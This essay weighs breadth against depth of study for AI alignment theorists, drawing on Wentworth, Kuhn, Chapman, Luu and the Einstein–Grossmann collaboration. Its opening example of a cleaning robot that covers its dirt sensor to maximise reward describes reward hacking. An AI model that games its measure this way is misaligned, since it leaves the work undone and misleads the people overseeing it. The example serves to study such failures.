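# Studying many technical fields as a source of frames for AI alignment theory

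## What a frame is and why alignment theorists look for them in other fields

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, funds work in the field. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) describes the goal as AI that does what people want without causing damage, and that people can still supervise and correct. Much of the difficulty is that the systems keep changing. A method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and nobody can run experiments on a system that does not exist yet.

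Theory is one response to that difficulty. Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train models, test them and look inside them. A theorist tries to establish what holds for a whole class of systems, including future ones, by proposing definitions, building simplified mathematical models and proving what follows. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a group that studies agent foundations (the theory of systems that pursue goals), describes many of the group's problems as removing confusion or finding definitions. UK AISI's alignment team looks for guarantees about what a training method will produce in the limit. It treats these guarantees as one part of a case for safety, alongside experiments on real models.

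An alignment theorist has to start from some view of what kind of problem alignment is. A frame is a way of looking at a problem that suggests what to ask, what to approximate and what to ignore. This use of the word follows John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who writes in *Framing Practicum* (2021) that much of the value he gets from mathematics comes from such tools rather than from detailed calculations. A technical model, by contrast, is a simplified description of a system, usually mathematical, and precise enough to draw conclusions from. The equations for how a thermostat regulates a room's temperature are an example. Someone who has learned those equations may keep the frame even after forgetting them, and may look at a hormone level or a government budget and ask what measures it, what pushes it back when it drifts and how long the delay is.

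A person's library of models is the set of technical models they know well enough to recognise where each might apply. The source field is the field that a borrowed model or frame comes from. Breadth means knowing many fields, each at about the level of one or two introductory courses. Depth means knowing one field well enough to do research in it. Only limited time prevents someone from having both, and the advice in this area is mostly about study time.

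### One robot, three frames

Suppose a cleaning robot is trained to increase a number, called its reward, that rises as its dirt sensor detects less dirt. The robot can get the maximum reward by covering the sensor with a cloth and leaving the room dirty.

A control engineer sees a feedback loop with a faulty sensor. Let the true amount of dirt be d and the reading d + b, where b is the sensor's error. An ordinary controller keeps acting until the reading hits its target, say zero, at which point the amount of dirt is −b. If the sensor reads three units too low, the room settles at three units of dirt. A stronger motor will not help, because feedback can correct for weak motors and muddy shoes but not for errors in the sensor it relies on. The cloth is a worse case. With the cloth on, the reading is zero whatever the state of the room, so no processing of the reading can recover the true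 amount of dirt. Engineers call such a state unobservable. They ask whether the true state can be reconstructed from the available signals and, if not, which extra signal would make that possible. In this case, the weight of the dust bag might.

An economist sees a contract that pays for a measured proxy. The owner is the principal, who wants something done, and the robot is the agent, which does it and responds to the contract's terms. Suppose the robot can put effort c into cleaning and effort f into fooling the sensor, and that this effort costs (c² + f²)/2 in battery charge and wear. The sensor reading improves by c + kf, where k is how effective fooling is relative to cleaning. If the owner pays a reward of β per unit of improvement, a robot that maximises reward minus cost will choose c = β and f = kβ. The cleaning is worth c to the owner, who gains nothing from the fooling but bears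 the cost of both, and so does best by setting β = 1/(1 + k²). When fooling the sensor achieves nothing, k is 0 and the best reward is 1. When fooling is three times as effective as cleaning, the best reward is a tenth of that, and a reward of 1 would leave the owner worse off than having no robot. The economist therefore asks how strongly to reward a measure that the agent can influence, and what the agent could do to influence it besides the intended work.

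Alignment researchers already use this frame. UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* proposes to model alignment as a game between a human principal and an AI agent, and to ask which safety proposals still work when the agent can take actions that nobody foresaw. The agenda also shows that borrowing results from economics requires care. The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that a principal who does not know everything the agent might do is best served by a linear contract, roughly a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that the agent cannot take actions, such as sabotage, that would severely harm the principal. That assumption may be reasonable for a sales team but is hard to justify in alignment theory, and UK AISI lists finding a version of the result without it as an open problem.

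A statistician may be less interested in the cloth than in how the robot came to behave as it does. Its behaviour is the result of selection, because training tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well on a noisy measurement. Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor adds independent errors with the same distribution. The top scorer among ten candidates will on average score about 2.2 above the mean, while its true quality is only about 1.1 above. Among a thousand candidates, the top score rises to about 4.6 and the true quality to about 2.3. The wider search found a better robot, but the score now overstates its quality by twice as much, even though no robot has cheated. If extreme values are far more common in sensor errors than in quality, the winner of a very large search may be barely better than average.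 The statistician asks how much of a winning score is luck, and how that changes as the search widens.

The three frames lead to different repairs, and none of the repairs can replace the others. The engineer would add a second sensor, but the economist would see it as one more measure for the robot to game. The economist would weaken the reward, but scaling down every score doesn't change the ranking, so a robot could still be selected because it was lucky. The statistician would measure the winner again, which would expose a robot that won by luck but not one that will put the cloth back on for the retest.

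David Chapman, who did artificial intelligence research at MIT in the 1980s, argues in *Thinking about thinking* (2013) that no frame is correct. Every formulation of a problem leaves out details of reality and is false if taken literally, so it can only be judged by its usefulness. He says a formulation must make the distinctions that the solution depends on and simplify the problem enough for someone to solve it. The engineer's simple model simplifies the problem well but misses an important distinction. It treats a sensor clogged with dust and a sensor that the robot has covered as the same fault, even though only in the second case might the robot try to get around the repair.

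Chapman's own career includes an example of each kind of success. Dozens of researchers had worked on "classical planning", the problem of finding an order of actions that achieves several goals at once, before he restated it in mathematical logic and produced a simple method that he could prove always worked. He credits this to having happened to take the right logic courses. He also proved that no efficient general solution exists, which was puzzling because people act sensibly all day long. He and his colleague Phil Agre then spent a couple of years watching people do things and concluded that the problem was badly formulated, because most everyday action does not resemble it. They were helped most by a tool from ethnomethodology, an anthropological way of describing what people do. This is one researcher's recollection, and it shows only that changing the frame can sometimes succeed where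 more effort within the old frame could not.

### Kuhn's notion of a paradigm

In most sciences a newcomer does not have to choose a frame. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, explained why in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Researchers in a mature science work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) summarizes the cycle Kuhn described. Researchers solve puzzles with the paradigm's tools, results they can't explain pile up, a crisis follows in which people argue about fundamentals, and in time agreement shifts to a new paradigm. A field that has not yet had its first paradigm is called preparadigmatic, and it lacks agreed concepts, methods or standards of progress.

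Kuhn's example was optics before Newton. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, was fairly free to choose which experiments and phenomena to discuss, and responded to rival schools as much as to nature. Wentworth quotes Kuhn's passage in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) and says it very much applies to alignment, where he thinks researchers lack the right frames as well as the answers.

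*The Plan* (2021) argues that alignment researchers do not know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts. They can make up answers, but it sees little reason to expect those answers to hold for new kinds of system. For example, an approximation may fit one class of neural networks and fail on the next. It contrasts this with launching satellites, where engineers know the subproblems and have good reason to think that their way of dividing the work will suit the next mission too.

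This is why the choice of frame matters so much in alignment. In a settled field, a poor choice wastes some of one researcher's time, and colleagues will usually point it out. Where there are no agreed standards, the frame also determines what a researcher will count as progress. The engineer, the economist and the statistician could each keep publishing improvements to the cleaning robot, by three different measures, and have no common way to tell whether it was getting safer. Wentworth compares this kind of work to extending the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon. By contrast, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another of its research agendas, suggests that a well-chosen formal concept might make problems in AI security that now look hopeless far more tractable, as the concept of entropy did for information theory.

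People disagree about whether alignment as a whole is still preparadigmatic, and the term itself makes the question harder to settle. In *Conversation about paradigms*, an online discussion among people interested in alignment, one participant remarked that those who use the term do not seem to share a precise meaning for it and that most have not read Kuhn.

Sharkey objects in the case of one branch, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs. He argues that it was never preparadigmatic, because it inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959, and they disable parts of a network as neuroscientists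 disable parts of a brain. His point about the history seems fair, but he adds that the inherited paradigm has not led to much progress in neuroscience and that the current wave of interpretability work has entered a crisis. His argument is therefore not a reason to stop looking for better frames.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, does not use Kuhn's vocabulary, but his *Alignment is not solved* (2026) fits less well with the view that the field cannot recognise progress. He reports that researchers can now measure progress in several areas, including automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months of 2025, and relatively simple changes to training brought some kinds of misbehaviour close to zero. Wentworth would presumably reply with the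 glider example again and say that a rising score is good news only if it tracks the right thing. Leike accepts much of this. He calls the auditing measure very imperfect, and he considers the alignment of systems whose actions people can no longer understand an unsolved problem. He hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest. The disagreement is then about whether present methods, extended step by step, can produce such a model.

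Employers and funders in AI safety mostly favoured existing research directions in 2024. yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) held 31 interviews with senior people in the field for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted strong experimenters. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new ones. These interviews are evidence of demand and do not settle whether the established directions rest on the right concepts.

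The theorists' route has not yet produced a paradigm either. In *The Plan*, Wentworth forecast that alignment would have a workable one in about five years, and that time is almost up. At the end of 2025, he and David Lorell counted one major mathematical foothold in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, a theory of which summaries of a physical system capture everything that matters at a distance. They described the search for the next foothold as wide open.

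### Breadth or depth

Few people in these debates deny that other fields have something to offer. UK AISI chose its 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and the fields they draw on include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One project brings in Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists who helped develop the theory of information design and will now apply it to AI. In this kind of borrowing, specialists apply the methods of their own fields. A single theorist could instead learn a little of many fields and borrow from them, but this relies on recognition, which means noticing, without being told, that a known model fits a new problem. Psychologists study the wider ability to use in one setting what was learned in another. They call it transfer, or "far" transfer when the two subjects are unlike.

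There are four main views on how best to prepare for alignment theory. Wentworth argues in *Study Guide* (2021) that the obvious tools have already failed, so a theorist should know many fields just well enough to spot which of their models might apply. Others favor depth, because they think the most valuable frames come only to people who have studied one subject far beyond its introductory courses. A third group would start with the alignment problem itself and study a subject only when the work calls for it. A fourth would rather form new concepts than borrow any, arguing that a borrowed frame brings the assumptions of the field it came from.

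## The argument for breadth

Wentworth has made the fullest case for knowing many fields lightly. In *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (2021), he sorts technical problems into two groups. People basically understand the first group, which includes building bridges, treating infections and running satellite navigation. These problems may require many kinds of specialist, but enough money and effort will reliably solve them. The second group includes fusion power, cancer, high-temperature superconductors and neural networks, where more money may achieve little until somebody finds a new way of looking at the problem. His main claim is that a person can specialise in problems nobody understands, regardless of field, because the same general skills help with all of them.

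*Study Guide*, which he wrote seven months later, applies the idea to alignment. Taken together, the two essays make roughly this argument:

1. If a field's own concepts and techniques were enough to solve a problem, specialists would be solving it reliably and it would count as understood.
2. Nobody yet understands alignment in this sense, so the tools that alignment researchers already have are not enough.
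3. The missing tools must come from somewhere else, which mostly means other fields.
4. Nobody can say in advance which fields those are, because the obviously relevant tools have already fallen short.
5. The first one or two exposures to a subject give a student most of its frames, and further study adds less each time.
6. The slow step in borrowing a model is recognition. Anyone who has noticed that a model fits can look up the details.
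7. A theorist should therefore know many fields, each just well enough to recognise where its models might apply and to try them out roughly.

Wentworth uses fusion to illustrate the need for outside tools. If the existing models of hot plasma are not good enough to build a power plant, a newcomer who masters them will at best match the plasma specialists, who are stuck. To do better, the newcomer has to know something the specialists don't.

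He recommends learning to model anything, because intuitions about one system often come from another, and it is hard to predict which other system will help. If a student couldn't even begin to describe some system mathematically, and a field has good tools for describing it, he thinks the student should learn that field. He remembers differential equations as the turning point in his own education, when he went from knowing how to model a few isolated things to knowing how to model all but a few.

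The advice to study lightly has exceptions. *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* matches several uses for knowledge to the amount of study each needs. A quick pass through statistics is enough to learn of pitfalls that a student would never have thought to check for. A tool that someone will use directly, such as programming, requires in-depth practice. Light study is meant for models that a theorist only needs to recognize.

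### Proset

Wentworth's example of recognition comes from Proset, a variant of the card game Set. Each card has dots of various colours. The player must find a group of one or more cards on which every colour appears an even number of times (zero counts as even). He wanted a method that a computer could run quickly for any number of cards.

Five cards are marked with dots in four colours. Card A has a red and a yellow dot, B has yellow and green, C has red, green and blue, D has yellow and blue, and E has all four colours. The cards can form 31 different groups, few enough to try them all. But each extra card roughly doubles the number, so twenty cards make over a million groups and a hundred make about 10³⁰.

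The faster method starts with a table that has a column for each card and a row for each colour. Each entry is 1 if the card has that colour and 0 otherwise.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let a equal 1 if card A is in the group and 0 if it is not, and define b, c, d and e in the same way. Red dots appear on cards A, C and E, so the group contains a + c + e red dots, and this number must be even. In arithmetic modulo 2, even numbers equal 0 and odd numbers equal 1, so 1 + 1 = 0 and the condition for red is a + c + e = 0. The other rows give a + b + d + e = 0 for yellow, b + c + e = 0 for green and c + d + e = 0 for blue.

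The table is now a matrix, and the player is looking for its nullspace, the set of choices that make every row sum to zero. Students learn to find a nullspace by row reduction, which combines rows to eliminate unknowns. This is especially easy modulo 2, because anything added to itself is zero.

- Adding the red row to the yellow row cancels a and e and leaves b + c + d = 0.
- Adding this new yellow row to the green row cancels b and c and leaves d + e = 0.
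- Adding this new green row to the blue row cancels d and e and leaves c = 0.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Card C is therefore out. The green row gives d = e, the yellow row gives b = d, and the red row gives a = e. All four remaining unknowns are equal, so they are either all 0, which is the empty group and against the rules, or all 1. The answer is A, B, D and E. Yellow appears on those cards four times, and red, green and blue twice each.

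For a hundred cards and a hundred colours, row reduction takes on the order of a million elementary steps. Linear algebra also shows that a solution must exist whenever there are more cards than colours, because there are then more unknowns than equations. This is hard to see from the cards themselves.

The calculation is easy, but it is harder to see that "choose some cards" means a list of zeros and ones, that "an even number of times" means arithmetic modulo 2, and that each colour is an equation. A player who sees this can look up the method and copy it. Wentworth points out that introductory linear algebra courses give students a lot of practice at row reduction and much less at recognising linear systems outside the classroom.

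The example is good evidence that recognition can be hard even when the calculation is easy. It is much weaker evidence that a first exposure is enough for recognition, because Wentworth knew linear algebra well. He reports in *Study Guide* that learning it took him many passes, through three textbooks, two courses, and then two more courses on linear systems. He had also tried to use it to beat the financial markets, factor large integers and solve some notoriously hard computing problems, and he credits those attempts with preparing him to see the nullspace in Proset.

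Proset is also easier than alignment because its rules define exactly what counts as a solution, and a known model fits them perfectly. Alignment theorists often have to work out what would count as a solution before they can look for a model that supplies one.

### Which subjects generalise

Nobody can study every field, so the advice to study widely needs a rule for choosing among them. Wentworth's favourites include probability, information theory, algorithms, control theory, optimisation, microeconomics and linear algebra. He is less impressed by abstract algebra and topology, two branches of pure mathematics with a reputation for generality. Abstract algebra studies systems defined by rules for combining their elements, and topology studies the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. He says both apply very widely, but the insights they offer into a practical problem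 are usually either irrelevant or easy to notice without them.

Wentworth gives Proset as an example. Row reduction modulo 2 is the sort of thing students meet in an abstract algebra course, but anyone who understands ordinary row reduction can work it out without one. When a reader of *Study Guide* objected that analysis, algebra and topology are the foundations of modern mathematics, even for people with practical interests, Wentworth replied that these were the prerequisites he would skip. Later courses usually cover the useful parts again when students need them. He learned the measure theory he needed from mathematical finance, for instance.

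Another reader would put abstract algebra right after calculus and linear algebra. Studying it taught this reader to think of symmetry as whatever stays the same under certain operations, and of a large structure as what a few elements generate. The reader added that looking for what the permitted operations leave unchanged is a useful habit in mathematics generally. These are frames in the sense Wentworth cares about. The reader conceded that the useful part of many advanced subjects is a handful of concepts, which teachers could present separately.

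I would not treat Proset as settling this in Wentworth's favour, and neither should a student choosing courses.

A student of abstract algebra has studied arithmetic modulo 2 as a system in its own right, so they might more quickly think of it when they see the words "an even number of times". If recognition is the slow step, making that connection sooner helps more than being able to reconstruct the method afterwards.

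Wentworth is harsher still about learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a system's performance on past examples carries over to new ones. He told a reader that he knew of no practically useful result from it, though he allowed that this could be his own ignorance. UK AISI, by contrast, funds alignment projects that draw on it. There is some tension between saying that nobody knows which field will help and ruling out particular fields. Wentworth could answer that a field's record on many past problems is a fair guide to the next one. That seems reasonable, but he relies mostly on the record from problems he happened to work on.

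### Physicists and footholds

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth returns to the question of who can do this work. He accuses most of the field of "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He attributes this partly to selection, since researchers who take on hard problems may correctly see that they are getting nowhere and leave, while those who choose easier problems have results to show and keep their funding.

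The other part is that people turn away from hard problems. His example is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone or something has tampered with the sensors. The cleaning robot with a cloth over its dirt sensor is a small instance. An imagined researcher called Carol wonders whether she could do without accurate sensor readings. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to start, and she goes back to something easier.

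In Wentworth's experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start on them straight away. He thinks the work requires roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and says that a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, does not give comparable general skill. He cares about the skill rather than the credential, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He blames the field's troubles largely on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, because their typical science and engineering students lack this background. He would recruit physicists instead and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

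In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he explained that he chose physicists partly for raw intelligence but mostly for the many applied-mathematics tools they know. He wrote that people usually find a foothold by noticing an analogy with something they already know and borrowing the tools that worked there. He thought self-study could supply most of this knowledge in principle, if the student stayed motivated.

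Several other explanations fit the observation about physicists equally well. Postdoctoral physicists have come through years of competitive selection, and each has spent a doctorate on one narrow subject, so an advocate of depth could claim the same example. Wentworth doesn't compare physicists with equally able people who studied as many tools outside physics, which would be needed to separate these explanations. Seeing a way into a problem also doesn't guarantee progress on it. One commenter pointed out that theoretical alignment work seems to lack reliable feedback on whether it is heading towards anything useful, and without that feedback a researcher may find it hard to tell a good analogy from an attractive one.

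Other commenters doubted that technical knowledge was what the field most lacked. One thought that a willingness to stay confused for a long time was rarer, and noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory. A second suspected survivorship bias, since many obsessed people may have spent their years on the wrong thing. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie agreed that too many junior researchers were going into interpretability but was highly sceptical that recruiting a group of physicists would be productive. A doctoral student in field theory, the sort of person Wentworth hoped to attract, had no concrete research ideas yet but expected that some might come from working on the problem with somebody for a while.

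Wentworth had cited ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a gathering of people who could see routes forward. One of its organisers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, answered with a parody in which a physicist turned alignment researcher named John prefers provocative dismissal to careful engagement, because engagement would require him to understand what other researchers are doing. Gietelink Oldenziel is himself sympathetic to mathematical theory. He thinks that the field neglects it and that it may prove crucial, but he expects it to produce results through contact with ordinary experimental work. If he is right, a separate community of physicists would be a mistake even if physicists are as useful as Wentworth believes.

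The essay was reassessed in the annual review of LessWrong, the forum where it appeared. In *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* (2026), the organisers asked for more thorough assessments, especially critical ones, of the leading posts. One reviewer, who gave *The Field of AI Alignment* −4 points, said that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of the researchers MATS trains. The reviewer also argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and that most of the essay amounts to a complaint that other researchers don't share his taste for physics-like approaches. Another reviewer, writing more briefly, dismissed the essay as armchair psychology whose remedy was to recruit smarter people.

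A favourable reviewer gave it +4 and found the accounts of streetlighting, flinching and recruitment insightful. The reviewer did not score it higher because good alignment work can also come from following curiosity and well-developed research taste, without aiming directly at the big problem. The praise did not cover the claim about physicists, which on the available evidence is one experienced researcher's impression of the people he has met.

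### Gaps in the argument

The argument is weakest where it infers that a field whose own tools fall short should borrow from another. Another field may have the right tools, but they may also not exist yet. Newton could not have borrowed calculus from another field, because he and Leibniz had yet to invent it. The field may also lack information rather than tools. Fusion and cancer research are difficult partly because the decisive experiments are slow and expensive, and alignment researchers cannot experiment at all on systems that do not exist yet. A borrowed model might help them decide what to measure, but they would still lack the measurements.

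Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that the existing tools may not really have failed. Many researchers in language and computer vision once insisted that neural networks were only matching surface patterns and that enlarging them was no progress towards real intelligence, but enlarging them turned out to be a large part of the answer. This example fits poorly with Wentworth's division of problems, because a great deal of money and computing power produced much of what the builders of neural networks wanted even though nobody understood the networks. Gao thought that interpretability might be at a similar stage, when nobody can tell whether it is a first step or a dead end. Another commenter similarly complained that Wentworth's pessimism about particular methods rested on worst-case objections, not on proofs that the methods could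 never work.

Wentworth replied that one can often tell that a piece of work will not help by asking whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed. But he accepted much of Gao's point about interpretability, saying it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. This is a sizeable concession because interpretability is an established line of work within the field, even if it inherited many of its methods from neuroscience.

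Even when another field has the right model, a theorist who has taken only one or two courses in it may not have met that model. Einstein's theory of gravity is the classic example of successful borrowing. The geometry he needed already existed, but as a commenter mentioned, his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, directed him to it. The case supports looking outside one's own field, but it also suggests that asking a specialist can substitute for studying the subject oneself.

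A more modest argument still holds, which is that specialists have usually tried the tools of their own field, so a newcomer's unfamiliar tool is more likely to be one that nobody has tried. Breadth is therefore a reasonable bet for some researchers, though not a requirement for the field. How good the bet is depends on how often a model from an introductory course fits a new problem and how often the person who took the course notices, and neither can be worked out by reasoning alone.

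Wentworth's evidence on both points is mainly his own history. He traces his key thoughts on alignment to a great many sources. But someone who has studied twenty subjects will naturally trace ideas to many of them, and this does not show how well an equally able person who had studied three would have done. *Study Guide* acknowledges at the start that alignment researchers give wildly different advice, that the advice usually matches the path each of them took, and that his own is no exception. Although he recommends studying many of the subjects only lightly, most of the material took him five or six years, starting from the end of high-school basics. He also covered far more ground than most people he knew, and did not know how much of that was due to natural ability and how much to motivation.

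The argument has a little support from elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, wrote in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered that line of research and had once supported her own, engaged too little with earlier work in other areas. She blamed hubris, and said the institute had looked for nails when it should have looked for hammers. Her account suggests that a theory group can suffer from ignoring what others have worked out, though it does not show that each member should have studied more fields. One reader returned to Wentworth's *Study Guide* after four years and realised that it described what they had studied in the meantime. They had enjoyed it and found the tools useful for modelling the world, but could not yet say whether the tools would help to improve it.

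## The argument for depth

People who favour depth usually begin by denying that a first course or two gives a student most of a field's frames, which the argument for breadth assumes. If the best frames in a subject come late, someone who takes the introductory course in twenty subjects has taken the least rewarding course in each.

### Insights that come late

One reader of *Study Guide* suggested amending its advice. The reader would study one small topic, or at most two or three, in extreme depth, because past a certain point the usual boundaries start to shift and the whole subject looks different. The main example was formal grammars, which computer scientists use to sort languages by the memory a machine needs to check that a text obeys the rules. A regular language, such as the set of correctly written phone numbers, needs only a fixed amount of memory. Correctly nested brackets of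 several kinds form a context-free language, and checking them takes a stack, a pile of notes that grows by one at each opening bracket and shrinks by one at each closing bracket. Context-sensitive languages need still more flexible memory.

Students meet this classification in a first course on the theory of computation. The reader had learned to use it to estimate how easily an attacker could exploit a parser, the part of a program that reads a file. A parser is in effect a machine and the file is the program it runs, so whoever writes the file decides what the machine does. A regular format lets an attacker steer the parser only among a fixed number of states. A context-free format gives the attacker indirect control of a stack. For instance, a file with a hundred thousand opening brackets and no closing ones would make a carelessly written parser run out of memory. The reader thought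 that a context-sensitive format lets an attacker program the machine more or less freely, within limits that its designer has often set too loosely.

The reader doubted that anybody gets such shifts from the basics alone, and suspected that a student who always stops at the broad outline is learning not to look at details. Gietelink Oldenziel, the conference organiser who parodied Wentworth's essay, quotes a related remark by the mathematician Saharon Shelah on his forum profile. Shelah distrusts the word "technical" because people often apply it to the parts of a work that are hard to understand and contain its main new ideas. A theorist who plans to look up the technical details later may therefore be skipping the main new ideas.

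One person's account can't show how common these late insights are. The example is also a problem for the argument, because the insight fits in a paragraph that someone who has taken one course can follow. People can therefore use the frame without the depth that may have been needed to find it. Generalists can borrow any late insights that specialists have written down, but the rest are available only to people who study the field in depth or know someone who has.

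### What a first course leaves out

Light study can also leave out the conditions under which a model holds. Someone who remembers only that Carroll's theorem favours linear contracts will miss its assumption that the agent cannot do severe harm. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* similarly warns against assuming by default that the conditions behind singular learning theory, a geometric theory of statistical learning, hold in a given system. A beginner may not know to ask about such conditions, as a specialist would.

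Dan Luu, a programmer who used to work as a hardware engineer, describes the general pattern in *Cocktail party ideas*. People at parties tell him how they would build a rival to Google's search engine or build railways more cheaply. When he asks for details, they usually don't know which sub-problems they would have to solve. He thinks they assume a subject is only as complicated as their own understanding of it. He cites an experiment by Rebecca Lawson in which 94 people tried to draw a working bicycle and 60 of them made at least one gross error.

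Some of Luu's examples concern people inside the field. A student who had nearly finished a doctorate in computer architecture asked why Luu's company didn't simply put two processor cores together, as its competitors had. The company had been working on a two-core chip for more than a year. The cores have to share memory correctly, which Luu guesses at least doubles the work of testing a chip. The student knew about architecture but not enough about the layers beneath it.

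A physicist with almost ten years' experience of very low temperatures wrote to Luu admitting the same fault. The physicist's team was trying to keep parts of a quantum computer within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. The heat flow through a joint is P = aTⁿ, where T is the temperature. Physicists know the exponent n for each kind of heat transport. The coefficient a depends on the metal, the shape of the parts and even the number and type of screws, and physicists can usually guess it only to within a factor of ten. Whether the computer stayed cold depended entirely on a, so the team had to measure it. The physicist had the right frame, but it didn't supply the value of a. The team also found serious misconceptions among people with fifteen or twenty years in the field, so long experience doesn't guarantee understanding either.

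Most of Luu's examples come from engineering problems that specialists already understand, and Wentworth would also consult a specialist on those. Luu's warning about outsiders who don't know a field's sub-problems applies less directly to alignment, because nobody has a full list of alignment's sub-problems. But the source field is usually well understood, so the warning does apply to a theorist who has taken one course in it and wants to apply one of its models to alignment.

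Experts are prone to seeing their favourite field everywhere. For example, someone who judges formats by their grammar would rate a parser for a regular format as fairly safe, but an off-by-one error can still make that parser overwrite memory. A person who knows only one field can elaborate its models in many ways but has few rival models to compare them with. Years of investment also give that person a reason not to look for rivals, though only data on scientific careers could show how much this harms specialists' work.

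### Einstein and Grossmann

A group of specialists can have more breadth than any one of its members. If a physicist, an economist and a logician discuss the same problem, each can point out when a model from their own field fails, and each can object when another applies a favourite field too widely. Einstein's search for a theory of gravity is a well-known case of this division of labour, and historians can follow it closely because one of his notebooks survives.

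By early 1912 Einstein had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time. In this theory the speed of light, c, varied from place to place. He described the separation between two nearby events by the formula

ds² = dx² + dy² + dz² − c²dt².

To deal with rotation and other kinds of motion, Einstein needed a formula with ten varying coefficients instead of one. At some point he noticed that it resembled Gauss's theory of curved surfaces, in which the distance ds between nearby points is given by ds² = E dx² + 2F dx dy + G dy², and E, F and G vary across the surface. *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (2013) recounts that he had learned Gauss's theory from a lecture course as a student in Zurich.

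He now needed equations that described how matter determines the ten coefficients and that kept the same form in any coordinates, but he didn't know how to find them. In August 1912 he moved back to Zurich, where his old friend Marcel Grossmann was a professor of mathematics, and told him, "Grossmann, you must help me, otherwise I'll go crazy!" *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011) quotes Einstein's recollection that Grossmann went through the literature and soon found that Riemann, Ricci and Levi-Civita had already solved the mathematical problem. Their method, the absolute differential calculus, included Gauss's surfaces as a special case.

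Einstein and later historians differ on how much Grossmann contributed. *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012) quotes Einstein as writing that his friend had only guided him through the literature and had added nothing of substance to the results. The notebook suggests that Grossmann did more, since his name appears beside the Riemann tensor, which measures curvature, and beside a candidate for the left-hand side of the gravitational equations. Einstein signed the physical part of their joint 1913 paper, and Grossmann signed the mathematical part, in which he extended the existing calculus and proved that Einstein's equation for the balance of energy and momentum held in all coordinates. According to *Einstein Against Singularities* (2024), Grossmann's exposition became the template for Einstein's own later accounts of the mathematics.

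Grossmann was not a specialist in this calculus. His research was in synthetic geometry, which works with figures and constructions instead of coordinates. He contributed by finding a difficult literature, reading it and reworking it for a new purpose, which takes years of mathematical training but not necessarily in the right subfield.

The collaboration came very close to the answer. Straumann shows that the notebook contains the correct equations for weak gravitational fields, about three years before Einstein published the final theory. Einstein rejected them largely because he was sure that space stays flat in a weak, unchanging field, and the equations implied that it curves slightly. He had warned in an earlier paper that this assumption might be wrong. The curvature doesn't affect the motion of slow bodies in such a field, so the equations agreed with Newton's after all. He and Grossmann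 published different equations, and he returned to the abandoned approach only in the autumn of 1915.

This story partly supports both sides. Einstein saw the connection with curved surfaces because of a course he had taken as a student, the sort of acquaintance Wentworth recommends. The course led him to the right question, but he still needed a mathematician's help to find the tools and months of hard work to learn them. The mistake that delayed him was in physics, his own speciality, so more mathematical breadth would not obviously have prevented it. The case is also famous because Einstein succeeded, and historians have less reason to write about physicists who consulted a mathematician and learned nothing useful.

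Einstein had two advantages in asking for help that an alignment theorist may lack. By his own account, which may be too tidy, he could put his difficulty to Grossmann as a question in pure mathematics. Alignment theorists seldom have a question that precise, and without one a specialist doesn't know what to look for in the literature. Grossmann was also an old friend at the same university. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving out of universities and into AI companies and non-profit organisations, which puts theorists further from the specialists they might ask. Funders can partly make up for this, as UK AISI did when it brought in Bergemann and Morris, and small groups already specialise in borrowed theories such as computational mechanics.

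### How much study recognition takes

Much of the dispute comes down to how quickly study pays off, and a simple model shows why. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a theorist divides H hours equally among n fields, and each field has a probability p of containing a model that would help. If a field does contain one, a theorist who has studied it for h hours has a probability r(h) of recognising the model and testing it properly. The chance of success in any one field is then p·r(H/n), and the chance of at least one success is

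1 − (1 − p·r(H/n))^n.
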